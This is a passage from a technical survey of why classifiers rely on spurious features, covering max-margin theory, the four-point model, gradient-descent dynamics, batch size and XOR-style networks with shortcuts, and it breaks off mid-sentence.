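- They drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images, in a pattern that matched the class on half the training images. Breaking the match at test time cost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- They tinted pictures of cats and dogs blue or green regardless of the animal, with only about 20 green pictures among 18,000. When every test picture was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were green.
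- They added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever the class. Brightening the line at test time cost at least 27 points.

In the experiment with the brightened line, the affected channel also contained a faint copy of the picture, so it mixed invariant and spurious features, as in the example with weights (0.8, 0.4). As a control, the researchers blanked out the picture in that channel and left only the line. Brightening the line then no longer hurt accuracy. In the cats and dogs experiment, colour had no correlation with the label. The researchers trace the failure to a less visible correlation between the label and a component of the difference between the two colour channels.

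### Fitting the minority with noise

The geometric skew relies on variation in the invariant feature. Puli and colleagues removed that variation and found another route to the same failure. Their data model is the four-point model with noise added:

x = (B·z, y, δ), where z = y with probability p and z = -y otherwise.

The vector δ consists of d - 2 standard normal numbers, independent of each other and of the label. The max-margin classifier would ignore z if there were no δ, but it can use this noise to fit the minority.

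In the experiment described earlier, with d = 300 and about 100 minority examples among 1,000, the scale B was 10. After 50,000 passes through the data, the linear model classified every training example correctly. On new data, it classified about 90% of the majority group correctly but only about 30% of the minority. The same dependence on the spurious feature appeared with a penalty on the weight norm and in neural networks.

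A smaller minority makes it easy to see how the noise helps. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 training examples are in the minority, with 298 noise coordinates and B = 10.

1. Give x_sp a weight of 0.3. This adds 3 to every majority margin and subtracts 3 from every minority margin.
2. Choose noise weights that add exactly 4 to each minority margin, which brings it to 1. Random vectors in 298 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so fitting one example hardly disturbs the others. Each costs a squared norm of about 4²/298, and all five together cost about 0.27.
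3. Check the majority. Its noise is independent of the minority's, so the noise weights change each majority margin by a random amount with standard deviation √0.27, or about 0.52. The unluckiest of the 995 examples loses about 1.7 and keeps a margin of 1.3.

The total squared norm is 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36, compared with 1 for the invariant classifier. The lower-norm classifier fits the training set perfectly without using the invariant feature. Its noise weights match only the five training examples, so they don't help on a new minority example. The margin there is about -3, give or take 0.5, so the prediction is almost always wrong.

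The actual max-margin classifier may mix in some weight on x_inv. The theorem of Puli and colleagues limits how much. Let k be the number of minority examples among n. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if

n > N₀, k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 - 1/(3n) the max-margin weights satisfy B·w_sp > w_inv. The proof uses convex duality to show that some combination of the spurious feature and noise has a smaller norm than any separating classifier that relies more on x_inv. On a new minority example, the margin is then normally distributed around the negative number w_inv - B·w_sp, so accuracy on that group is at most 50%. This is a stronger conclusion than a positive spurious weight, and it answers the objection to the geometric-skew bounds.

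The theorem guarantees that the constants exist but doesn't give their values, so it is hard to say which real cases it covers. In the experiment, d = 300, k is about 100 and k·log(3n) is about 800, so the condition on d holds only if C₁ is below about 0.37.

### Is overparameterisation the cause?

A model is *overparameterised* when it has more parameters than training examples. In a 2020 paper, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues attributed much of the reliance on spurious features to overparameterisation. Puli and colleagues disagree. They argue that in the 2020 paper's model, the spurious feature adds information even when the invariant one is known, so the model cannot explain failures where the invariant feature determines the label. Their own linear model also relied on the spurious feature, even though it had only 300 parameters for 1,000 examples.

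A corollary makes the second point formal. If d = τ·n for some τ below 1, the theorem still applies as long as the minority's share k/n is below both 1/10 and τ/(C₁·log(3n)). The permitted share shrinks as n grows, so the result does not cover a fixed share, such as 5%, once the dataset is large enough.

This suggests comparing the number of parameters with the size of the minority group instead of the whole dataset, and in this data model we can make the comparison exact. Suppose no choice of noise weights increases the margin of every minority example, and none increases the margin of every majority example. Then, for any noise weights, at least one minority example has a margin no larger than w_inv - B·w_sp, so giving every example a margin of at least 1 requires w_inv - B·w_sp ≥ 1. The same argument for the majority gives w_inv + B·w_sp ≥ 1. These are the constraints of the four-point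 model, so the solution is again the invariant classifier.

Cover's result on random labels implies that, in large problems, weights on the noise coordinates can push all k examples toward their correct labels only if k is less than about twice the number of those coordinates. With 298 noise coordinates, the max-margin classifier should therefore drop the spurious feature entirely once the minority has more than about 600 examples, compared with about 100 in the experiment.

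Puli and colleagues are right that having fewer parameters than training examples does not prevent reliance on the spurious feature. But the failure they describe still depends on having many parameters relative to the size of the minority group, which is a kind of overparameterisation. This dependence also explains a conflicting result that they discuss. Ahuja and colleagues had concluded that ERM learns only the invariant feature when that feature is fully predictive, but their model has no noise coordinates to help fit the minority group.

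### When fitting every example rules out invariance

In the data model of Puli and colleagues, a training method other than max-margin can fit every example and still be robust. When there are fewer features than examples, a method that gives all examples the same margin returns the invariant classifier. But in some high-dimensional problems, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that no training method can both fit every example and be robust, so the trouble is not limited to the max-margin classifier.

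Their setting is a many-dimensional version of the two-Gaussian model. Given the label y, the input is normal with mean

y·(μ_inv + a·μ_sp)

and variance σ² in each of d coordinates. The two directions μ_inv and μ_sp are perpendicular to each other and unknown to the learner. The training data come from two environments, N₁ examples with a = 1 and N₂ with a = a₂, and the learner knows which example came from which. At test time a may lie anywhere from -1 to 1.

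The theorem is about classifiers that separate the training data with some room to spare. The *normalised margin* is the smallest training margin divided by ‖w‖ and by σ·√d, which is roughly the length of a typical input. Write N = N₁ + N₂. For any N₁ and N₂ above 65, any γ up to 1/(4√N), any target error ε and any a₂ above -N₁·γ/√(288·N₂), there exist signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension above N for which all of the following hold, each with probability at least 99%:

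- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with worst-case error below ε.
- The plain average of the vectors y_i·x_i separates the training data with a normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
- Any classifier that a learning algorithm produces from the data, and that separates them with a normalised margin above γ, has a worst-case error of at least 50%. Here μ_inv and μ_sp point in random directions.

In these problems, the classifier w = μ_inv is robust and fits every training example when ε is small enough. But no algorithm can reliably tell it apart from the many other classifiers that separate the training data.

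Because the directions are random and the dimension is high, any component of w that is not a combination of the training inputs is nearly useless for prediction, so the proof can take w = Σ β_i·y_i·x_i. The inputs are also almost perpendicular to each other, so each example gets most of its margin from its own coefficient β_i. If a₂ = 0, only examples from the environment with a = 1 contain the spurious direction, and w contains μ_sp in proportion to the sum of their coefficients. Those examples could not all have positive margins if that sum were zero, so w cannot avoid the spurious direction. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the invariant one, w contains at least as much of μ_sp as of μ_inv, and it classifies at most half of examples correctly at a = -1.

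The two-stage algorithm avoids this by giving up on fitting every example:

1. Split the data from each environment in half. From one half, compute the average of y·x separately for each environment, which gives two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂.
2. On the other half, choose two numbers v₁ and v₂ for the classifier v₁·w₁ + v₂·w₂. Make its average margin as large as possible, subject to the larger of |v₁| and |v₂| being 1 and to its average output on positive examples being equal in the two environments.

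With enough data, equal outputs imply v₁ + a₂·v₂ = 0, which removes the spurious direction. If a₂ = 0, the algorithm sets v₁ to zero and uses only the average from the environment where the spurious feature is uninformative. The constraint works because the final stage fits two numbers instead of d. The guarantee requires the environments to differ, because if a₂ = 1, the data would not be enough to identify the spurious direction.

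In simulations with 800 examples at a = 1 and 100 at a = 0, Wald and colleagues also tried five existing methods designed to learn invariant classifiers. These clearly beat ERM in low dimensions. Once the dimension was high enough for them to fit every training example, their worst-case accuracy fell towards ERM's, while the two-stage algorithm remained robust. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random features from a fixed network, with a penalty for treating the two backgrounds unequally. The penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit all the training data. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

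The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and its proof assumes a dimension at least proportional to N². When the two environments are of similar size and γ is small, the proof also requires the invariant signal to be much weaker than the spurious one. Puli and colleagues correctly point out that the best predictor for the training distribution uses the spurious feature here too. But missing information can account for only a small part of the failure, because the target error ε can be arbitrarily small. A classifier that ignored the spurious direction would lose almost no accuracy, yet no method that fits every training example can find one.

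### Wrong labels

With unlimited data, random label noise can lead ERM to the invariant classifier. Qiao and Low (2024) show in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that label noise can instead lead ERM away from that classifier when data is limited and the model is overparameterised.

The analysis starts from data that the invariant features separate perfectly, then flips each label with probability η. A large set of irrelevant noise features lets the model memorise any example that its other features misclassify. The analysis then compares the norms of two classifiers, one that uses the invariant features and memorises the examples they misclassify, and one that does the same with the spurious features.

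The invariant classifier has to memorise only the flipped labels, a share η of the data. The spurious classifier has to memorise every example on which the spurious feature disagrees with the recorded label. If the feature agrees with the true label with probability p, this share is p·η + (1 - p)·(1 - η). The difference is

(1 - p)·(1 - 2η).

For 1,000 examples and p = 0.95, the numbers are:

| Flipped labels | Invariant classifier memorises | Spurious classifier memorises | Difference |
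|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 230 | 30 |
| 40% | 400 | 410 | 10 |

Label noise thus removes most of the invariant classifier's advantage. The comparison then depends mainly on the norm each classifier needs to use its features. Qiao and Low assume that the invariant features need the larger norm, as an animal's shape is harder to capture than the colour of the ground. They prove that if the squared norm for the invariant features exceeds that for the spurious features by at least n·(1 - p)·(1 - 2η)·C, where C is the average squared norm needed to memorise an example, then with high probability the spurious classifier has the smaller norm overall. More label noise makes this condition easier to meet. The max-margin classifier is then not the purely invariant one, though it may still combine both kinds of feature.

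Their simulations with overparameterised logistic regression are consistent with this. Without label noise, the invariant classifier had the smaller norm, but with enough noise, the spurious one did. Errors rose much more on the minority group than on the majority. More data reduced both, even with noisy labels.

In the same paper, several methods that use environment labels during training are less sensitive to label noise than ERM, in theory and in synthetic experiments. If the mechanism mattered much in practice, these methods should also beat ERM on real datasets with deliberately corrupted labels. Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that they do, and conjecture that ERM's failures from spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice than in theory. Their real-data experiments used pretrained networks, which may already represent the invariant features well enough to make them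 easy to use, in which case the theorem's condition would fail. A simpler possible explanation is that the alternative methods have drawbacks that cancel their benefit, and comparing final accuracies cannot distinguish the two.

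## How slowly gradient descent sheds a spurious weight

The max-margin classifier of the four-point model ignores the background, and gradient descent converges to its direction, but training always stops after a finite time. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on this model, the spurious weight's share of the total norm seemed to level off well above zero, at a value that rose with p. The model can be solved exactly, and the solution explains why.

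### The exact solution

Take B = 1, start both weights at zero and let the learning rate be very small, so that training time t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Use the exponential loss exp(-margin), which behaves like the logistic loss once margins are large. The average loss is

p·exp(-(w_inv + w_sp)) + (1 - p)·exp(-(w_inv - w_sp)).

The sum w_inv + w_sp is the majority group's margin, and the difference w_inv - w_sp is the minority's. Following the gradient, each grows at a rate that depends only on itself:

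d(w_inv + w_sp)/dt = 2p·exp(-(w_inv + w_sp))

d(w_inv - w_sp)/dt = 2(1 - p)·exp(-(w_inv - w_sp)).

Integrating gives

w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt), w_inv - w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 - p)t).

Half the difference of these two lines is the spurious weight. It rises towards ½·ln(p/(1 - p)), while the invariant weight grows like ln t without limit. For p = 0.9:

| Time t | w_inv | w_sp | Ratio w_sp/w_inv | Training loss |
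|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.000001 |

For large t, the ratio is close to 1.1/ln(0.6t), so halving it requires roughly squaring t. It would not fall to 1% until t ≈ 10^48.

The times in the table are long in practice. Nagarajan and colleagues used 2,048 examples, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001. At those settings, one pass through the data advances t by 0.064, so reaching t = 1,000 takes about 15,600 passes.

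Training with the logistic loss follows nearly the same path. The majority margin m satisfies m + exp(m) = 1 + 2pt, the minority margin satisfies the same equation with 1 - p in place of p, and the three ratios become 0.56, 0.17 and 0.08.

### Why the weight stays

Nagarajan and colleagues give the usual explanation. All examples have the same loss at the start, so the first gradient step moves the weights along the average of y·x. In the four-point model that average is (1, 2p - 1), or (1, 0.8) at p = 0.9, and the classifier immediately takes on a spurious weight 0.8 times its invariant weight. Later gradients could correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the correction takes exponentially long.

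The exact solution changes one detail of this account. On the exponential loss the spurious weight never falls at all. Its rate of change is

dw_sp/dt = exp(-w_inv)·(p·exp(-w_sp) - (1 - p)·exp(w_sp)),

and the bracket stays positive until w_sp reaches ½·ln(p/(1 - p)). This is also the weight that would minimise the loss if the background were the only feature. The invariant feature appears only in the factor exp(-w_inv), which slows the approach to that value without moving it. The classifier becomes less dependent on the background only because the invariant weight outgrows the spurious one.

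At p = 0.9 there are nine majority examples for each minority one, so the two groups' gradients on w_sp cancel when a minority example has nine times the loss of a majority example. Under the exponential loss, this happens when their margins differ by ln 9, which is twice the limiting value of 1.1. After that, both margins grow together and the difference stays the same.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance in numbers a *statistical skew*. It differs from a geometric skew, which depends on which points occur in the training data and persists however long training lasts. If both groups are equally common, the spurious weight stays at zero throughout training.

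### When the leftover weight causes errors

On the four points themselves, it causes none, because both margins are positive from the first instant.

Errors appear when the test data go beyond those points, with a larger spurious feature or with animals that are harder to recognise, whose invariant feature is smaller than 1 in size. The earlier conditions for zero error turn the ratio of the weights into two thresholds for an animal on the wrong background:

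| Time t | Background must be this many times larger to cause errors | Or invariant feature must be weaker than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.1 | 0.08 |

The training data may well include hard animals too. If they are equally common in both groups, the same balance of pulls keeps B·w_sp at or below ½·ln(p/(1 - p)) throughout training. That limit is 1.1 at p = 0.9 and 2.3 at p = 0.99. A background of the usual size can therefore overturn a prediction only if the invariant features contribute less than the limit to the margin. If a classifier is trained until every example has a margin of 10, a statistical skew is unlikely to cause errors on examples like those it has seen. A geometric skew has no such limit, because the spurious weight grows in proportion to the other weights.

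### Bounds beyond four points

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for tasks that meet the five constraints described earlier. The invariant part of the input may now have many dimensions, but its distribution in the training set must be identical in the majority and the minority, so that there is no geometric skew. Training again uses the exponential loss, starts at zero and takes infinitesimal steps. Let M be the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example, and let c = 2(2M - 1)/B². For large enough t and every training example, the ratio

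B·w_sp / |w_inv·x_inv|

is, up to constant factors, at least

ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 - p)))] / (M·ln(t + 1))

and at most

ln(p/(1 - p)) / ln(t + 1).

Both expressions are zero at p = 0.5, increase with p and shrink like 1/ln t. Earlier results on convergence to the max-margin direction already allowed a rate this slow. The theorem adds the dependence on p and a lower bound, which rules out faster convergence.

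The proof treats the two parts of the ratio separately. The spurious weight has the upper bound just described, and it reaches a fixed positive level early in training. The proof relies on the theorem of Soudry and colleagues for the growth of the invariant part.

The bounds are not tight. For the four-point model at p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the constants in the proof place the ratio between 0.02 and 0.32, and the exact value is 0.17.

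### Copying the majority

In real data, a small minority group usually produces both skews at once, so a failure cannot be traced to either one. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the skews by duplicating examples, which does not change the max-margin classifier.

The experiment on handwritten digits used two versions of each of 30,000 images. In one version, an extra channel agreed with the label, and in the other it disagreed. These 60,000 images formed the control set, which had no skew of either kind. The skewed set also included 270,000 copies of randomly chosen images from the majority group, where the channel agreed with the label, so the ratio of majority to minority was 10:1. A fully connected network was trained on each set.

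The CIFAR-10 version used a ResNet, 5,000 photographs and a coloured line with ten possible patterns, one for each class. Every photograph appeared once with each pattern, which gave a control set of 50,000 images. Copying the images whose pattern matched their class raised the total to 455,000.

At test time the researchers changed the size of the spurious feature and how often it matched the label. In both tasks, the network trained on the duplicated data lost more accuracy under these changes than the control network. This result is more convincing for the digits because the duplicated set gives 5.5 times as many training steps as the control set at the paper's default of 50 passes through the data, and extra steps should by themselves reduce any leftover weight on the spurious feature.

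The control network on CIFAR-10 was not completely robust either, although its training set had no skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes, specific to how networks learn representations. So the experiment shows that imbalance in numbers makes networks less robust, but it may not do so only through the four-point mechanism.

They also trained a linear classifier on a table of people's habits to separate lower from higher levels of obesity, with use of public transport as the spurious feature. They duplicated examples so that the majority made up 75% of the 500 examples in one set and 85% in the other. Training ran for up to 10,000 passes, far beyond zero training error, and the weight on public transport was still shrinking slowly, more slowly in the 85% set. With a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01, 10,000 passes correspond to only about t = 1,600.

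### The first moments of training

When B = 1, the minority's margin rises from the start, but a stronger spurious feature can first push it below zero. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, work out when this happens for very wide networks trained on the logistic loss. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a wide network trains like a linear model on fixed features. One part of the network takes the invariant features as input and another takes the spurious ones, with strengths β_inv and β_sp. A linear classifier on the four-point model is the case β_inv = 1 and β_sp = B².

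At the start of training the expected margins change at these rates:

- majority: ½·[β_inv + (2p - 1)·β_sp]
- minority: ½·[β_inv - (2p - 1)·β_sp]

The minority's loss therefore rises at first whenever (2p - 1)·β_sp > β_inv. At p = 0.9, this happens when the spurious feature is more than 1.25 times as strong as the invariant one, which in the four-point model means B is above 1.12.

Fazla and Hashemi also compute how these rates themselves begin to change. The majority margin always slows down, because its examples have less and less loss left to drive it. The minority margin speeds up if

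(2p - 1)·β_sp·(β_sp + β_inv) > β_inv·(β_inv + (2p - 1)²·β_sp),

which at p = 0.9 needs β_sp to be above about 1.02·β_inv. As the majority examples become well fitted, they stop pushing the spurious weight up, and the minority benefits. If the minority margin is falling, "speeding up" means that the fall slows. When both margins slow down, the majority's does so more strongly. With B = 1 and p = 0.9 the deceleration is 0.405 for the majority and 0.005 for the minority, which agrees with the exact solution for the logistic loss.

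These formulas rest on a linear approximation and describe only the first instant, so they can't show how long the minority's bad start lasts, but the four-point model can. On the exponential loss with p = 0.9, the spurious part of the output never exceeds ½·ln 9 = ln 3, and the invariant weight is always at least ln(1 + 0.6t), so the minority's errors end by t = 3.3, whatever B is. Trained networks show a similar order of events. In a ResNet-50 that Fazla and Hashemi trained on Waterbirds, the output from the background alone settled much sooner than the output from the bird alone.

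### Batch size

So far, every step has used the gradient over all the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch instead, and we can see in the four-point model why this helps the minority.

Take B = 1, p = 0.9, the exponential loss and a large learning rate of 1. A full-batch step averages over both groups, so the first step raises the minority margin by only 0.2. With a batch of one example, nine steps out of ten don't affect the minority margin at all, because the vectors y·x of the two groups are perpendicular. The tenth raises it by 2. If the batches contain exactly one minority example in ten, the ratios of spurious to invariant weight are:

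| Steps | Full batch | Batch of one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The advantage is large at first and nearly gone after 1,000 steps. Early on it also depends on chance, because about a third of runs draw no minority example in the first ten steps, and in those runs the two weights are equal. Averaged over runs, though, the minority margin after ten steps is still higher with single examples, 1.39 against 1.14.

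*On the Potential of the Four-Point Model*, a 2025 workshop paper, studies the same question and reports that the model can explain why classifiers learn the invariant feature faster with small batches.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) give a more general explanation in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They proved that SGD with a small but finite learning rate stays close, on average, to the path of gradient flow on a modified loss. This loss adds a penalty on the squared gradients of the individual batches, and with small batches the penalty's size is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

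In the four-point model with B = 1, the average squared gradient over batches of one example is

2p·exp(-2·m_maj) + 2(1 - p)·exp(-2·m_min),

where m_maj and m_min are the two margins. For the full batch, p and 1 - p are squared. At p = 0.9 and equal margins, the minority's term is then 1/81 of the majority's instead of 1/9. A full-batch penalty is thus mostly about the majority, and in the table full-batch descent with its large steps does slightly worse at first than the exact solution for infinitesimal ones (0.47 against 0.46).

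*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues, 2026) proves that SGD reduces linear models' reliance on the spurious feature, more so with larger learning rates and smaller batches. Full-batch gradient descent did not give this benefit, and the paper finds that it may even increase the reliance. It reports the same benefit from SGD in deep networks on several benchmarks. *The Silent Helper* (2025) likewise found that strengthening this effect of SGD raised worst-group accuracy, and that better overall generalisation did not fully explain the gain.

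*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2025) points to a related mechanism, in which a network trained at a high learning rate is confidently wrong on examples that contradict the spurious feature. These examples have large gradients and so produce large steps. That fits the first ten steps in the table, but in the four-point model with B = 1 the benefit fades during further training. If it lasts in deep networks, something absent from this simplest case must sustain it.

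### Steps that do not shrink

The delay comes from shrinking gradients, and dividing the gradient by the current loss keeps the steps from shrinking. In the four-point model with B = 1 and the exponential loss, the invariant weight then grows at a constant rate of 1, because its gradient equals the loss. If s is the new training time, w_inv = s and the ratio is about 1.1/s. Halving the ratio now requires doubling the training time rather than squaring it, and the ratio reaches 1% at s = 110, compared with t ≈ 10^48 before.

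Normalised steps speed up training, but the weights still pass through the same values in the same order, so stopping at a training loss of 0.001 gives a ratio of 0.17 with or without them. They help only if training continues to a far smaller loss.

Adam, the most common optimiser for networks, rescales each weight's step separately. Without its averages over past gradients, it would move every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In the four-point model, both weights then rise together until they reach ½·ln(p/(1 - p)), and the minority margin stays at zero until then. After that, the spurious weight stops and the invariant weight keeps growing at a constant rate. This simplified version of Adam starts out worse than gradient descent and later has the same 1.1/s decline as normalised steps.

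Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, because it is known to speed up convergence to the max-margin classifier. The four-point model gives little support for this suggestion. With a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² and p = 0.9, the minimiser of the exponential loss has a ratio of 0.19 at λ = 0.001 and 0.09 at λ = 0.000001. Gradient descent without the penalty reaches 0.19 at about t = 500 and keeps improving, while training with λ = 0.001 stays there.

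## Networks that learn their own features

In the models so far, the invariant feature was a coordinate of the input or a weighted sum of coordinates. A network that receives pixels must construct the animal's shape from them, which is much harder than extracting the colour of the ground. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones (*simplicity bias*), so they learn a simple spurious feature faster at first. This slows the learning of the invariant feature, because examples that the spurious feature already classifies correctly have little loss left.

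### XOR with a shortcut

The most complete account of this process is the XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar. It follows a network trained in the ordinary way, both layers at once, from its random starting weights to its final error rates. Every input has d coordinates, each +1 or -1:

- x₁ and x₂ determine the label through y = -x₁·x₂, so y = +1 exactly when they differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR).
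- x₃ agrees with the label except with probability λ. This makes λ the minority group's share, which was 1 - p in the four-point model.
- The other d - 3 coordinates are coin flips.

Neither x₁ nor x₂ carries any information about the label on its own, and no weighted sum of the two classifies all four combinations correctly. A network can do better. Each of its neurons computes a·max(0, w·x), and the output is the average over neurons. Four neurons are enough for a classifier without errors, because

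y = ½·|x₁ - x₂| - ½·|x₁ + x₂|

and |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, -z).

Training uses SGD on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Because no example repeats, memorising noise coordinates doesn't help the network, whereas the linear model of Puli and colleagues fitted its minority group that way. A geometric skew can't be the cause either, because x₁ and x₂ have the same distribution in both groups.

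Glasgow proved in 2024 that when x₃ is just another coin flip, such a network learns XOR from roughly d examples, up to powers of log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar build on that proof to show that with the shortcut present, the same order of sample size produces a network with accuracy at least 1 - d^(-C) on the majority group and at most d^(-C) on the minority group, where C is a large constant. This happens with probability at least 1 - d^(-C). If the starting weights are much smaller, the theorem requires far larger batches, so the network trains on much more data and still does not learn XOR.

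### How the shortcut gets ahead

Each neuron starts with a random weight vector w of small length θ, so its component in any particular direction is about θ/√d. The two components that matter are the weight on x₃ (the spurious weight) and the component along the direction the neuron would need for XOR (the XOR weight). Training with learning rate η passes through three phases.

1. **Alignment**, about √(log d/d)/η steps. The gradient pushes each neuron's spurious weight towards the sign of its output weight a. Spurious weights that started with the opposite sign cross zero, and from then on every neuron favours the label that x₃ indicates.
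2. **Growth**, about log log d/η steps. The spurious weights grow exponentially. By the end, the network's prediction is simply x₃ on nearly every input.
3. **Suppression**, the rest of training. The spurious weights grow more and more slowly, while the XOR weights barely grow at all.

The XOR weights also grow exponentially in the growth phase, but at first they grow much more slowly than the weight on x₃. While the network's outputs are still small, the gradient on w is roughly a times the average of y·x over the inputs that activate the neuron. Since x₃ correlates with y, the gradient on its weight is about the same size however small that weight is. x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with y over all inputs. They correlate with it only among the inputs that activate a neuron already leaning in the XOR direction, so the gradient on the XOR weight is proportional to that weight. At d = 100, this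 makes the initial gradient on the XOR weight about ten times smaller than the one on x₃'s weight.

In the suppression phase, the majority examples have margins close to some number γ and the minority examples have margins close to -γ, where γ is an average of the squared spurious weights. Each step changes a spurious weight w_sp by about

η·w_sp·(1 - λ - 1/(1 + exp(-γ))).

This is positive as long as γ is below log((1 - λ)/λ), the log-odds of the label given x₃ alone. Meanwhile, two effects limit the growth of the XOR weights. The majority examples have little loss left, so their gradients shrink like exp(-γ). Also, x₃ now almost entirely determines whether a neuron is active, so x₁ and x₂ no longer correlate with the label among the inputs that activate it.

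LaBonte and Muthukumar need λ to shrink faster than 1/log d only in the proof of this last phase, not for the alignment and growth phases. The misclassified minority examples push the spurious weights down with a combined force of about λ, while the majority examples push them up with a force of about exp(-γ). By the end of the training time the theorem covers, γ has reached about log log d, so exp(-γ) is about 1/log d, and λ has to stay well below that. The bound falls slowly (1/log d is 0.22 at d = 100 and 0.07 at d = 1,000,000), but any fixed minority share, such as 5%, eventually exceeds it.

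The paper's simulation showed all three phases with d = 100, λ = 0.1, ten neurons, θ = 0.01, η = 0.05 and batches of 5,000. Here λ is only about half of 1/log d, so the suppression appears in practice somewhat outside the range the proof covers.

The results are also restricted to two-layer networks, ±1 inputs and one feature of each kind. LaBonte and Muthukumar state that the results don't hold for Gaussian inputs, because the proof relies on exact formulas for the gradient on Boolean data.

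### A minority share that does not shrink

If λ is constant, γ overshoots log((1 - λ)/λ) and the spurious weights then start to fall, which weakens the suppression and may let the network learn XOR after all. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence for this from simulations. When λ was large enough, several neurons learned the XOR direction around step 500, and the network came to classify both groups perfectly. The neurons had separated into two sets, one with large XOR weights and small spurious weights, and another that kept large spurious weights and small XOR weights.

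They also analyse an idealised single neuron. Once its spurious weight has settled, its XOR weight grows exponentially at rate

2λ(1 - λ)·log((1 - λ)/λ)

until it overtakes the spurious weight. The table gives the resulting times for an initial XOR weight of 0.001, which is typical for d = 100 and θ = 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Minority share λ | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time until it overtakes |
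|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 570 |

For λ in the theorem's range, this time grows faster than log d, but the theorem covers training only up to a time of order log d. The theorem may therefore describe a long delay rather than a permanent failure, though nobody has proved that the network would succeed with longer training. The formula is also unreliable for weak correlations. Because it ties the idealised neuron's output weight to its spurious weight, it gives a growth rate of zero at λ = ½, even though XOR is easy to learn there.

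The factor 2λ(1 - λ) has a simple origin, which Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already found. Suppose one part of the network has learned the spurious feature and outputs its log-odds. Under the logistic loss, a majority example then pulls on the rest of the network with weight λ and a minority example with weight 1 - λ. The average pull is

(1 - λ)·λ + λ·(1 - λ) = 2λ(1 - λ),

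compared with ½ in a network that has learned nothing yet. So the learned shortcut multiplies the gradient for the invariant feature by 4λ(1 - λ), which is 0.36 at λ = 0.1 and 0.04 at λ = 0.01.

### How much simpler the shortcut is

In the XOR model the spurious feature is linear and the invariant one is quadratic. Qiu and colleagues varied this difference in complexity using Boolean inputs, where one function of some coordinates determines the label and another function, of different coordinates, agrees with the label most of the time. Their simplest functions are parities, which are products of k coordinates (XOR is the case k = 2). When training starts, each additional coordinate in the product shrinks the gradient by a factor of order √n, where n is the number of input coordinates. A simpler spurious parity can therefore have a larger gradient at the start than the invariant one, even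 if it agrees with the label only some of the time.

Two-layer networks of 100 neurons, trained on fresh data, took more epochs to closely match the invariant function when the spurious feature was simpler, but even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the invariant one caused a delay. A stronger spurious correlation also delayed the match, but only beyond a threshold. The factor 4λ(1 - λ) would produce a similar pattern, since it is still 0.96 at λ = 0.4 and 0.84 at λ = 0.3, and falls steeply only as λ approaches zero.

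LaBonte and Muthukumar prove the delay with precise rates for one pair of features. Qiu and colleagues cover many pairs, but they do not follow training from start to finish, and their slowdown formula assumes the spurious part has already reached its optimum.

Their experiments also show that training does not always follow the order of events in the XOR model. A *staircase* function takes the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and networks learn it one term at a time. With a spurious staircase of 7 terms and an invariant one of 14, the network learned both together, from the short terms to the long ones. It never relied on the spurious feature alone, so its mistakes partway through training identified the minority examples poorly.

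The spurious feature usually survived after the network had learned the invariant one, as it did in the XOR simulations. Once a network has learned both, its loss depends on their contributions to the margin exactly as in the four-point model. The spurious contribution that minimizes the loss is log((1 - λ)/λ) when the invariant contribution is zero, and it falls only to half of that as the invariant contribution grows, which is the limit in the four-point model. Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero in the limit, but their plots show little decline at realistic margins. The spurious contribution did shrink significantly when the correlation was weak, with 60% agreement.

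### Strength and consistency

A network can also rely more on a shortcut than on the invariant feature when the two are equally simple. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a two-layer convolutional network whose input consists of patches in any order. One patch contains the invariant feature with strength β_inv, one contains the spurious feature with strength β_sp, and the rest are noise. Each feature is a single direction, so they are equally simple. The network applies each filter to every patch, cubes the results and adds them up.

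Because of the cube, the overlap z between a filter and a feature grows at each step by an amount proportional to z², so small differences in growth rate lead to large differences in overlap. If two overlaps both start at 0.01 and one has a growth coefficient 10% larger, the slower one has reached only about 0.11 when the faster one diverges to infinity under this formula.

Deng and colleagues prove that the network learns the spurious feature first if

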